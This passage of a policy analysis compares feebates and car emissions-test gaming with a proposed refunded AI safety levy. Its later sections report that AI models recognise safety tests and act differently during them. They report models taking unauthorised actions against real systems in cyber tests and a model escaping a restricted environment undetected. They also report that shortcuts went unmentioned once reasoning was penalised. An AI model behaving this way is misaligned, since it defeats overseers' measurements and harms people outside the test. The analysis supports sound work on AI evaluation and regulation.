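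The conservative coalition that won the 2022 election had promised cheaper petrol and diesel, and on 7 November it announced that cars sold after the next day would earn no bonus. The government's explanation, quoted in KVD's *The climate bonus is removed completely* (2022), was that an electric car now cost about as much to own and drive as a petrol or diesel one. The government kept the extra tax. Lundberg and colleagues found that private leasing of electric cars then fell significantly, while other parts of the market held steady. Because of long delivery times, the Swedish government (Regeringen) still budgeted 1.3 billion kronor for old bonus claims in 2024.

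### Is a feebate politically safer than a tax?

Supporters of feebates argue that people who receive rebates will defend the scheme, and that the public accepts it more easily because the state keeps none of the money. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make the second point about emission standards that lead companies to subsidise clean products with money from dirty ones. France's experience seems to support the argument, since its feebate lasted 17 years while its 2009 carbon tax never took effect.

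But in both France and Sweden, the tax on high-emission cars outlasted the rebate because the rebate cost the government money. The rebate may still have made the tax easier to introduce.

New Zealand's scheme was also politically vulnerable, even though it paid about 192,000 rebates and charged only about 128,000 vehicles. Opponents successfully attacked it as a "ute tax", after the local word for pickup trucks. Ute buyers faced charges of $3,680 to $6,900 and often had no affordable low-emission alternative. The minister called the scheme regressive and said it had punished farmers and tradespeople, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Luxon heckled as govt ditches ute tax*. Rebates may also win little lasting support, because buyers have no further stake in the scheme once they receive one.

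Sweden's NOx charge has fared better. Its refund can't run a deficit, and the cleanest plants receive money every year. It also involves a few hundred plants rather than hundreds of thousands of voters, which may matter just as much. AI developers would be more like the plants, since they would be few and would pay or receive money repeatedly.

A government can reduce the risk of a deficit by setting the pivot below the average emissions it expects. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite simulations for Germany in which a feebate raised overall welfare only with a modest rate and a pivot well below average emissions. But a scheme with a low pivot normally raises net revenue, which makes it look more like the tax it was meant to replace.

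### The ratchet problem

If a government bases the next pivot on current performance, a firm that improves now will face a harder pivot later, so it may hold back on improving. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

The size of the effect depends on whose performance moves the pivot. In the last section's example, developer W had 40% of the industry's revenue, and a 10-point improvement in its risk score was worth $200 million a year with a fixed pivot. If W's pivot is instead its own score from the year before, W earns $200 million once and nothing afterwards. If the pivot is last year's industry average, W's improvement lowers it by 4 points, so W earns $200 million in the first year and $120 million in each later year. A firm with 1% of the industry's revenue would keep 99% of its first-year reward in each later year.

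Infrequent reviews can make it profitable for a firm to delay improving. Suppose the government resets the pivot every three years to the average in the review year. If W improves in the review year, it earns $200 million that year and $120 million in each of the next three, or $560 million in total. If it waits until the following year, it earns $200 million in each of three years, or $600 million, and also postpones the cost. In general, with a reset every n years, waiting raises the payments to any firm with more than 1/n of the industry's revenue, so yearly resets remove this reason to wait.

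Car schemes are a poor test of this behaviour because carmakers design their models for markets much larger than Sweden or New Zealand. They have little reason to hold back a cleaner engine to protect one country's pivot. A few large AI developers would have a much stronger reason to hold back improvements.

### Ways to move the pivot

The table compares four rules for the same AI industry. The average score starts at 40 and falls by 5 points a year. Revenue stays at $50 billion, so the state pays $50 million for each point the average is below the pivot.

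| Rule | Pivot in years 1, 2 and 3 | State's cost over three years | When developers know the pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 35, 30, 25 | zero | after the year ends |
| Timetable that falls 3 points a year | 37, 34, 31 | $600 million | years ahead |
| Last year's average | 40, 35, 30 | $750 million | at the start of the year |
| Last year's average, lowered to recover past deficits | 40, 30, 25 | $250 million | at the start of the year |

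If the pivot point follows a timetable set in advance, it does not tighten in response to developers' improvements as long as the government keeps to the timetable. But the scheme's yearly deficit grows if developers improve faster than planned, and the government is then likely to change the terms, as France did in 2010. A pivot point set at last year's average score follows progress a year late, so the scheme runs a deficit every year in which scores improve.

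The last rule limits the debt to one year's progress and repays it once scores stop improving, but it weakens the incentive for large firms. If W alone improved by 10 points, it would earn $200 million in the first year but just $40 million in the second, because the lower pivot would recover the deficit. The total of $240 million is what W would have earned over the two years if the pivot had been set at the actual average.

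### What this means for AI

Developers release new models every few months, so a pivot announced a year ahead could soon be out of date. A new entrant could also shift the average. But unlike car buyers, who need to know the charge when they buy, developers don't need to know the final charge when they release a model. A regulator could publish a forecast and then settle payments each quarter on the actual average. This would keep the fund balanced but bring back the weaker incentives for large developers described in the last section.

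The tests will change too. Sweden launched its car scheme a year before it knew the effect of a new European emissions test, according to *Statliga åtgärder för fler miljöbilar* (2020), by the national audit office, Riksrevisionen. The new readings were generally about 30% higher, and the government had to change the terms of the bonus.

Suppose a new AI test similarly raised every score by 30% while the pivot stayed at 40. The average would rise from 40 to 52, and the state would collect $600 million although no developer had become riskier. W's score would rise from 30 to 39, cutting its rebate from $200 million to $20 million. Moving the pivot to 52 would restore the balance, but every charge and rebate would be 30% larger than under the old test because the gaps between scores had widened. The regulator would need to run both tests on the same models for a while, then adjust the rate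 as well as the pivot.

Letter grades would bring back the problem with France's steps. Suppose a regulator treats every score from 40 to 49 as 45 and every score from 50 to 59 as 55. Developer Y, with revenue of $10 billion and a score of 50, could save $100 million by improving one point to 49. Developer X, with revenue of $15 billion, would gain nothing by improving from 45 to 40, although it would gain $75 million on a straight line. Bands also make small scoring errors expensive near a boundary. If the test wrongly gave Y a 50 instead of a 48, Y would lose $100 million, compared with $20 million on a straight line.

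## Whether a test survives being paid on: cars in the laboratory and on the road

France and Sweden charged car buyers according to a carbon dioxide (CO2) figure from a laboratory test that carmakers prepared for and paid for. Before 2007, little money depended on this figure. Once it determined taxes and fines, it fell much faster than fuel use on the road. By the mid-2010s, new cars used 37–55% more fuel than their official figures implied, depending on the data, and about two thirds of the reported improvement was false. A better test has since removed much of the gap for petrol and diesel cars, but plug-in hybrids now emit about five times their official figure.

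### How a car got its official figure

Until 2017 new cars in Europe took the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) test. A professional driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations, once for city driving and once for highways, while instruments collected the exhaust. A separate coasting test measured the car's drag. Carmakers had to print the result on labels and in advertisements, and governments used it for taxes and for the EU's limit on each carmaker's average emissions.

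Reynaert and Sallee (2019) explain in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* that the rules let carmakers submit a test car unlike the ones they sold. They could strip out optional equipment to save weight, remove the side mirrors and roof rack, tape over the seams and over-inflate the tyres. They could also tune the engine to run especially well at the speeds in the test. Independent companies did the testing, but carmakers paid them. American rules were much more explicit about the test car and the procedure.

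Preparing test cars in these ways did not improve the cars that customers bought. It was also cheap, because engineers who had learned to prepare one test car could do the same for every other model, whereas a real improvement usually adds to the cost of every car sold.

### How the gap grew

Researchers measure the gap as the percentage by which real emissions or fuel use exceed the official figure. The ICCT has tracked it for years, most recently with records from German drivers who log their fuel on a website (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff 2026, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*). *Real world and official fuel economy gap grows* (Auto Express) reports on an older ICCT series that covered over a million vehicles in eight countries. Reynaert and Sallee used Dutch fuel-card records.

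| Series | Drivers | Early gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Díaz and colleagues | German, mostly private | 4% (2001) | about 37% (2016) |
| Older ICCT series | European, private and company | 9% (2001) | 42% |
| Reynaert and Sallee | Dutch, mostly company | about 12% (1998) | almost 55% (2014) |

The levels differ partly because company cars tend to have larger gaps, but the gap rose steeply in all three series.

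Drivers in the Dutch data swiped a card whenever they bought fuel and typed in their odometer reading, so Reynaert and Sallee could calculate fuel consumption between visits. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for cars released in 2006 to less than 4 for those released in 2014. Actual consumption fell only from about 6.5 to 5.9 litres after 2008.

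Changes in traffic, driving habits or the mix of models could also have widened the gap. Reynaert and Sallee controlled for the model, fuel type, distance driven and date of each purchase, and separately for the car's age. In every version, the gap was 34 to 46 percentage points larger for cars released in 2014 than for the oldest cars. The gap also grew when they measured it in litres, so the percentage didn't rise only because official consumption fell. A fall in official consumption raises the percentage even if the extra fuel used by air conditioning, for example, stays the same.

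They estimate that about 65% of the improvement in official figures since the policies began was false. According to ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), official emissions from new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars, converted to old-test values, fell by 28 grams per kilometre between 2009 and 2022, while real emissions fell by only 10. This suggests that nearly the same share of the improvement was false over a longer period.

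*Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020) examines how carmakers cut average official emissions in seven European countries from 147 grams per kilometre in 2007 to 126 in 2011. Reynaert estimated how emissions depend on a car's weight, power and size, and found that changes in these characteristics explained none of the fall. For a car of given size and power, official emissions fell about 2.4 percentage points a year faster after 2007 than before, but on-road emissions fell only about 0.7 points faster. He concludes that about 70% of the extra improvement was gaming. His on-road figures come from the same fuel cards as the Dutch result, so they don't independently confirm it.

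### Taxes or the fleet standard?

Feebates were only one reason for carmakers to lower the official figure. The EU announced its fleet standard in 2007 and enforced it in stages from 2012 to 2015. France and Spain began taxing new cars by emissions in 2008, Germany changed its annual road tax in 2009, and the Netherlands changed its registration tax in 2010. Reynaert says that market data can't separate the effects of the standard from those of the national taxes. There was also no obvious comparison group, because every carmaker needed to make similar improvements to meet the standard.

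The size of the incentives suggests the standard mattered more. A carmaker well above its limit faced a fine of €95 per car for each further gram, while the French schedule of 2008 averaged about €20 per gram. But most carmakers had reached their targets by 2011, four years before the standard was fully binding, and Reynaert thinks national taxes help explain why. The cars designed to fall just below the French schedule's steps show that a feebate alone can distort a test, though nobody has measured how much of the European gap the French scheme caused.

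### Who gained from the false figures

Gaming hurts buyers by leading some to choose the wrong car. It also changes prices. Without an emissions policy, sellers can charge more for a car whose label understates its fuel use, because it looks cheaper to run. Under a policy, gaming also saves carmakers the expense of complying honestly, and competition makes them pass part of that saving on to buyers.

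Reynaert and Sallee simulated both effects in the Dutch market of 2007, with a standard that required a 5% cut in average emissions. If carmakers had complied honestly by changing prices to shift sales toward more efficient cars, the median price would have risen by €1,860. Gaming avoided this increase, which benefited buyers roughly ten times as much as poor choices harmed them. Buyers gained even if they believed the labels completely. They would not have gained if honest compliance had been good for them, for example because they undervalued fuel savings.

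Reynaert simulated the EU standard for one year's new cars under two scenarios, one in which 70% of the official improvement was gaming, as he had estimated, and one in which strict enforcement had prevented gaming.

| Effect of the standard | Gaming, buyers aware | Gaming, buyers fooled | No gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real CO2 emissions | −4.9% | −3.8% | −12.6% |
| Number of cars sold | −1.1% | −0.1% | −1.7% |
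| Loss to buyers (€ billion) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Loss to carmakers (€ billion) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Cost per tonne of CO2 avoided (€) | 265 | 292 | 173 |

Gaming cut the costs to buyers and carmakers by a third or more, but it eliminated more than 60% of the environmental benefit, so each tonne avoided cost more. The estimates of financial losses are very uncertain, but the emissions estimates are precise enough to show that gaming made a large difference.

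In AI, too, developers and their customers could both prefer a gamed safety score to expensive safeguards, while outsiders bore the extra risk. A regulator could not count on customers to complain, though a refunded levy would give rivals a reason to.

### Legal tuning and fraud

Much of this gaming was legal, or at least not clearly forbidden, but Volkswagen committed fraud with its diesel engines. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the cars contained a defeat device, software that detected a laboratory test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn, and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road the cars emitted far more NOx than the law allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

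The fraud concerned NOx, so it doesn't explain the gap in CO2, and it calls for a different remedy. To narrow that gap, a regulator can ban tape and over-inflated tyres, or pick the test car from a dealer's stock. But cars with a defeat device pass the laboratory test no matter how often an inspector repeats it or which car the inspector picks. The inspector has to measure emissions in conditions that the software doesn't recognise as a test. An AI model that recognised safety tests and behaved better during them would pose the same problem, even if its developer had not intended that behaviour.

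Weak enforcement encouraged both kinds of gaming. Reynaert cites a European Parliament report that blamed countries with large car industries for ignoring evidence that pollution controls worked poorly outside the laboratory. Reynaert and Sallee suspect that carmakers also felt safe because their competitors were gaming too. American regulators could quickly force Volkswagen to take its cars off the market, but they could hardly have done this to most of the industry. Governments might be similarly reluctant to punish their own AI developers if they see them as competing with foreign rivals.

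### A better test and its limits

In September 2017 the EU began replacing the NEDC with a more realistic laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). For cars registered in 2018, German drivers' emissions were 30% above the old official figures but only about 8% above the new ones. Part of the old gap therefore came from an unrealistic test rather than deliberate gaming. The EU also introduced road tests for NOx and particle emissions. The European Commission reports that national authorities must now check official CO2 figures by testing cars already in use.

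The ICCT had expected the new test to halve the gap, but warned in a 2015 press release that it might contain new loopholes. It recommended testing randomly selected production cars. The gap has since slowly grown again. On the German website it was about 12% for cars registered in 2023 and appears to have levelled off in 2024. The Government of the Netherlands' *Real-world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025) also reports a growing gap for petrol and diesel cars since 2022. For electric cars, official energy use has fallen while actual use has risen.

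Since 2021 new cars have also had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance. Garages read it during repairs, inspectors read it at periodic inspections if the owner agrees, and some cars transmit the data directly. Díaz and colleagues analysed nearly 8 million cars, excluding plug-in hybrids, and found a gap of 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, an article republished by e-mc2.gr, reports that the carmakers' association had objected that earlier ICCT data were not fully representative and that the meters were the only official source. The meters showed a larger gap than the earlier data, probably because they cover more company cars.

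The gap was much wider for plug-in hybrids. Their real emissions exceeded the official figure by 265% for cars registered in 2021 and by 401% for those registered in 2023, mainly because the official formula overestimates how much people drive on battery power. Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes that 85% of driving is electric, the car's official figure is 24 grams. If its owner drives only 25% of the distance on electricity, it emits 120 grams, five times as much. This can happen without any carmaker tampering with a test. An AI safety score would have a similar flaw if it assumed that business customers turned on safeguards that many of them left off.

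The false figures for plug-in hybrids also made the EU's progress look greater than it was. Average official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but real emissions fell by 15%. Nearly all of the real reduction came from fully electric cars. Among other cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%. The policy worked best for electric cars, where carmakers could not fake the result because there is no exhaust to measure.

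In 2027 the EU will change its assumption about electric driving, a change the Dutch government expects to narrow the gap for plug-in hybrids. The Commission also has to study whether to adjust each carmaker's results from 2030 if that carmaker's gap grows. Díaz and colleagues want the adjustment to start as early as 2027. It would stop carmakers gaining from a wider gap but would leave the existing gap in place.

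No fine depends on the meters' readings yet, so the meters have not been tested under the pressure that distorted the laboratory test. Carmakers install the meters and have to demonstrate their accuracy, so they might find ways to game them once money is involved. ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) stresses that the data will be reliable only if the meters are accurate. Sweden's NOx charge is more encouraging, since it has long depended on monitors that outside laboratories check.

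### What a distorted test can still do

The old laboratory figures became much too low, but they still helped to distinguish cleaner cars from dirtier ones. Reynaert and Sallee found that the average gap between laboratory and road figures rose sharply, but the variation in that gap between models did not. Carmakers seem to have gamed most of their cars to a similar degree.

A feebate can still work despite this kind of error if its pivot point moves with the average. Suppose three cars emit 180, 150 and 120 grams per kilometre on the road and sell in equal numbers. The rate is €50 per gram, and the gap between laboratory and road emissions rises from 12% to 55% for all three.

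| Real emissions (g/km) | Official figure, 12% gap then 55% | Payment at 12% gap | Payment at 55% gap, pivot follows average | Payment at 55% gap, pivot unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 161, then 116 | pays €1,340 | pays €970 | receives €890 |
| 150 | 134, then 97 | zero | zero | receives €1,860 |
| 120 | 107, then 77 | receives €1,340 | receives €970 | receives €2,830 |

If the pivot moves with the average, dirtier cars are still charged fees and cleaner cars still earn rebates, but both are 28% smaller unless the regulator also raises the rate. If the pivot stays where it was, even the dirtiest car earns a rebate, and the state pays for an improvement that never happened.

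But a carmaker that refused to game would do badly under the moving pivot. If its car emitted 150 grams on the road and its official figure stayed at 134 while its many rivals' cars averaged 97, its buyers would pay about €1,860. Reynaert and Sallee found a similar pressure under a fleet standard, which roughly tripled a carmaker's gain from being the only one to game.

Gaps also differ between makes. Excluding plug-in hybrids, Díaz and colleagues found an average gap of 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault among cars registered from 2021 to 2023. With those average gaps, a Renault with official emissions up to about 13% lower than a Toyota's would emit more on the road. Drivers' habits may account for some of the difference. A test with errors of this size can distinguish a small car from a large off-roader, but not two similar cars. If the leading AI developers had similar scores, such errors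 could decide which of them paid and which received a rebate.

American experience suggests that much of the distortion was avoidable. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, which republishes an ICCT press release, reports that the gap grew much less in the United States and that the figures buyers saw there were accurate on average. American fuel-economy rules had applied since 1978, so a test can stay accurate on average even when money depends on it.

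### A road test for AI

The AI equivalent of the old laboratory test would be a published set of questions put to a version of the model the developer chose. The developer could train the model on similar questions or submit it with stricter filters than customers get. Under the levy in the earlier examples, with the pivot fixed, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would save $300 million a year by lowering its score from 45 to 30, so it could spend heavily on passing the test and still save money.

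A road test would measure the product that people use. An independent scorer could open ordinary paid accounts, without telling the developer which ones, and try to get dangerous help from the model, much like testing cars bought from dealers at random. The scorer could also examine a random sample of real conversations, with users' identities removed, and count how often the safeguards failed. That would be closer to the fuel meter, and would show whether customers had switched off safeguards or found ways around them.

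The regulator could then compare each developer's results in the official test with its results in use. The European Environment Agency now publishes this comparison for cars, with data on 9.9 million vehicles registered from 2021 to 2024. If a developer's models did much worse in use, the regulator could base the levy on those results or add the difference to the official score.

Cars are easier to measure this way because a meter can count litres, whereas someone has to judge whether an AI's answer was harmful. Developers would also hold the records, so the scorer would need to check that they were complete, for example by searching them for its own test conversations. There might be no records for an open-weight model running on users' own computers. Random sampling also reveals little about rare events. If a safeguard fails dangerously once in a million conversations, a sample of a million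 has about a one-in-three chance of containing no failures.

Drivers cannot avoid a fuel tax by gaming a test, because they pay for every litre they burn. The nearest equivalent in AI is a charge for actual harm, but that charge would come too late for a catastrophe the developer could never pay for. A levy meant to prevent such catastrophes would have to rely partly on tests of how a model might behave in situations that have not yet occurred.

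## What can be measured of a pollutant and what can be measured of AI safety

Sweden can charge for nitrogen oxides because meters continuously record emissions in kilograms and outside laboratories check the meters. AI safety meets few of the conditions that make this possible. It has no common unit, the worst harms from AI are rare or have never happened, and many models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use. A regulator could still count things such as unsafe answers, incidents and security weaknesses. But a levy on these alone would miss much of the catastrophic risk and might draw developers' effort away from reducing that risk.

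### What makes NOx chargeable

The charge needs a single unit, so the Swedish Code of Statutes counts the two main nitrogen oxides in exhaust, nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, as nitrogen dioxide. A kilogram of nitric oxide counts as about 1.5 kilograms of nitrogen dioxide. The weights of the two molecules determine that conversion rate, so there is no need to argue about how to add the gases together.

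Operators must also test their instruments against known gas concentrations. The Swedish EPA's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13* (2025) gives the permitted error as 4%. The average unit emitted about 29 tonnes in 2023 and owed about 1.4 million kronor, so a 4% error would have changed its charge by about 57,000 kronor. The accredited laboratories that do the yearly checks could also be wrong, so the Swedish EPA arranges comparison tests among them.

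An operator can't escape the charge by failing to measure. A boiler that burns 100 GWh of fuel a year and turns 90% of it into useful energy would owe about 0.8 million kronor with average measured emissions, but 4.5 million on the standard value that applies without an approved monitor. The Act also extends Sweden's law on tax offences to the charge, so a false declaration can be a crime.

Even these rules have had weak points. Several operators missed the instrument test required every three years. The permitted error for oxygen readings was also uneven, because it was set at 4% of the concentration in the reference gas. An operator that tested with air, which is about 21% oxygen, could be off by 0.84 percentage points, while one that used a gas closer to typical exhaust, at 10%, could be off by only 0.4. The agency thought this steered operators towards air and proposed a limit of 0.4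 percentage points for everyone.

A boiler also emits NOx whenever it runs, so a year of readings gives a precise total and a few bad hours hardly matter. The harm roughly adds up, so ten plants that each emit a tonne do about as much damage as one plant that emits ten. The damage also depends somewhat on where the plants are, which the charge doesn't account for.

| Condition | NOx in Sweden | AI safety |
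|---|---|---|
| A common unit | Kilograms, counted as nitrogen dioxide | None that covers different risks |
| Continuous measurement at the source | A monitor on each production unit | Occasional tests, with little outside view of internal use |
| Calibration | 4% permitted error and a yearly outside check | No reference standard, and results that vary with test design |
| A costly default value | 1.5 times comparable emissions for up to 1,440 hours, otherwise 0.25 grams per megajoule of fuel | A regulator could copy this |
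| A common measure of output | Useful energy | Revenue, compute or use, each with gaps |
| Auditable records | Yearly audits and corrections for up to six years | Developers hold the records |
| Frequent harm that adds up | Emissions in every hour of operation | Some harms are frequent, but the worst are not |

### AI safety against the same list

A regulator could in principle use expected harm as a common unit for a stolen model and a failed misuse filter, but someone would have to estimate the probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that product-safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, but it finds no stable scientific consensus to draw on for AI. Most existing AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose models.

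A record without catastrophes is not enough to establish how risky a developer is. Suppose ten developers had each run powerful models for five years without a catastrophe. If they all had the same yearly risk, it could still be as high as about 6%, because at that rate they would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all fifty developer-years safely. With damage of $10 trillion, as in the earlier liability example, each developer's expected damage could be anywhere from almost nothing to $600 billion a year. The record would be even less useful for identifying which of the ten was the most dangerous.

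Much of the risk also arises inside the company, where no outsider can measure it directly. In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The test was meant to be a simulation without internet access, but someone had set it up wrongly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company identified the incident only in August.

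A regulator would also have to decide whether to score a model with its safeguards on or off. The tests in that incident ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with Anthropic's released models, as is standard for such tests. Testing without safeguards shows what a model could do if they failed, while testing with them shows what customers can get from it. The same model could score badly without safeguards and well with them. Either score could be out of date within weeks if the developer retrained the model or changed its filters.

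### Models that recognise tests

A boiler burns the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, and models often have the information to do so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, studied a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

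A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure how often models do act on it, using tools that read their internal states. In its audits, awareness of being tested shaped a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that reports these figures, criticises the company for barely estimating whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A levy would need that estimate to correct the score.

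Models from several companies can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about whether each record came from a test. Depending on the model, a random test record was rated as more test-like than a random record of real use 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly.

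The study also shows how far AI testing is from Sweden's 4% tolerance. Records of real use written by Claude models looked more genuine to every judge than those written by other models, so the choice of records could change the ranking. The best questions for one model could work poorly on another. Li and colleagues conclude that such choices can distort results by more than the models differ. They propose corrections but have no true value to check them against, whereas a Swedish operator can check an instrument against bottled gas of known concentration. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), covering 37 open models, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

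As with the cars' laboratory figures, a feebate could still work if every model's score improved by the same amount when it recognised a test, but unequal improvements would distort the payments. Suppose two developers' models are equally risky in use, but one model's score improves by 10 points when it recognises a test. If that model's developer had $20 billion in revenue, the error would save it $200 million a year at the rate used in the earlier examples, before any effect on the average.

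A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

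Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. That seems right, and it supports charging a fee for bad results. But a feebate also pays rebates for good results, which are hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models did better. The models may have had better training, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. A developer would deserve a rebate only for improvement that came from better training.

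### A penalty that changed the wrong thing

In a case Google has described, a penalty improved a measure of safety, but the underlying behaviour seems to have got worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of reward hacking, which is getting a good grade in training by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

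Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the figures, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An inspector who counted only mentions of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. If shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Mentions stayed about constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run, not part of any production model, and it can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But it suggests that a levy should not charge developers for problems their models report.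 If it did, regulators would lose one of their better sources of information, and developers might pay less without being any safer.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. The model explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has a good measure of output and the worker responds strongly to bonuses.

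The result is easiest to see with two tasks, one measured and one not. Let one more unit of the measured task be worth m to the employer, and one more unit of the unmeasured task be worth u. Suppose that each extra unit of the first leads the worker to do d fewer units of the second. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for each measured unit is

m − d × u

If the measurement is noisy, the best bonus is closer to zero, because the worker's pay then depends partly on luck.

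For an AI levy, suppose each point of measured safety is worth $20 million to the public and each point of unmeasured safety is worth $30 million. If a developer gives up half an unmeasured point for every measured point it gains, the best rate is only $5 million per point. If it gives up two thirds of a point, the best rate is zero. Some work improves both kinds of safety. If each measured point brought half an unmeasured point with it, the best rate would be $35 million.

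Nobody appears to have measured d for AI developers. It is probably positive for work such as tuning a model to specific test questions, since the same researchers could have studied something the test leaves out. It could be negative for work on better tools for understanding models, which might reduce many risks at once. A levy could also lead developers to hire more safety staff rather than reassign existing staff. The French car feebate is a mildly reassuring precedent because it counted only CO2 but barely raised other pollution.

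*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) concludes that it can be better to reward the measurable task less than one could, or to leave it out of the contract. This weakens one of the main arguments for refunding a charge, which is that the refund makes a high rate acceptable. A high rate applied to a partial safety score could do more harm than a low one.

The same problem also arises between the developer and its model. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives the example of a robot whose designer wants it to fetch coffee without hurting anyone, but rewards it only for fetching the coffee. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems. A levy would give the developer a reason to improve the score, and training on the score could lead the model to do well on the test without becoming safer in other ways.

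### What a regulator could count

Supporters of a levy can reply that it doesn't need a complete measure of safety. Sweden charges for NOx and regulates other pollutants separately. An AI levy could similarly be based on a few things that inspectors can count.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | Unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones | Harm a model does while carrying out an innocent request |
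| Reported incidents | Known cases of harm or unauthorised action | Cases that nobody finds or admits |
| Security audits | Weaknesses in the protection of model files | How the model itself behaves |
| Completed tests | Whether required tests took place | What the tests found, and risks they don't cover |

Refusal rates come closest to an emissions meter reading, because a tester can put thousands of requests to a model in a day. The score has to count refusals of harmless requests as well as answers to harmful ones, as the tests described in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* do, or a model that refused everything would look perfect. Even then, the rate doesn't measure what happens when a model goes ahead. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs in a simulated UK AISI test of whether models could get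 out of a restricted computing environment. When it did make an attempt in the most weakly protected version of the environment, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

A related measure is the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. It has the advantage of a physical unit. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. A levy could reward this progress, but experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Taking 40 times as long also doesn't reduce the risk to one fortieth, because one person who succeeds can tell others. The result also depends on which experts do the testing,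 so a regulator would need to use the same team each time, or several teams whose results it had compared, as Sweden does with its laboratories.

Incident reports are useful because they record actual events, but the number of incidents reported depends heavily on how hard a company looks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real systems without permission. It found a fourth, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A charge per incident would have raised Anthropic's bill by a third because it had missed some records and then looked again, while a company that never searched would have owed nothing.

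The regulator could charge more for incidents that a developer conceals. If outsiders would discover one in five concealed incidents, the charge for a concealed incident would have to be more than five times the charge for a reported one to make reporting cheaper on average. This wouldn't help if the developer had avoided looking for incidents, so the regulator would also need to require searches and repeat some of them itself. Automated searches can also miss cases, so UK AISI treats its counts of models cheating in tests as lower limits.

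Small samples also make the measured rate of bad behaviour imprecise. Nine bad runs out of 43 is a rate of 21%, but if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11% and 35%. Two developers whose models had the same true rate could easily get quite different scores. More runs would narrow the range for behaviour this common, though not for very rare failures.

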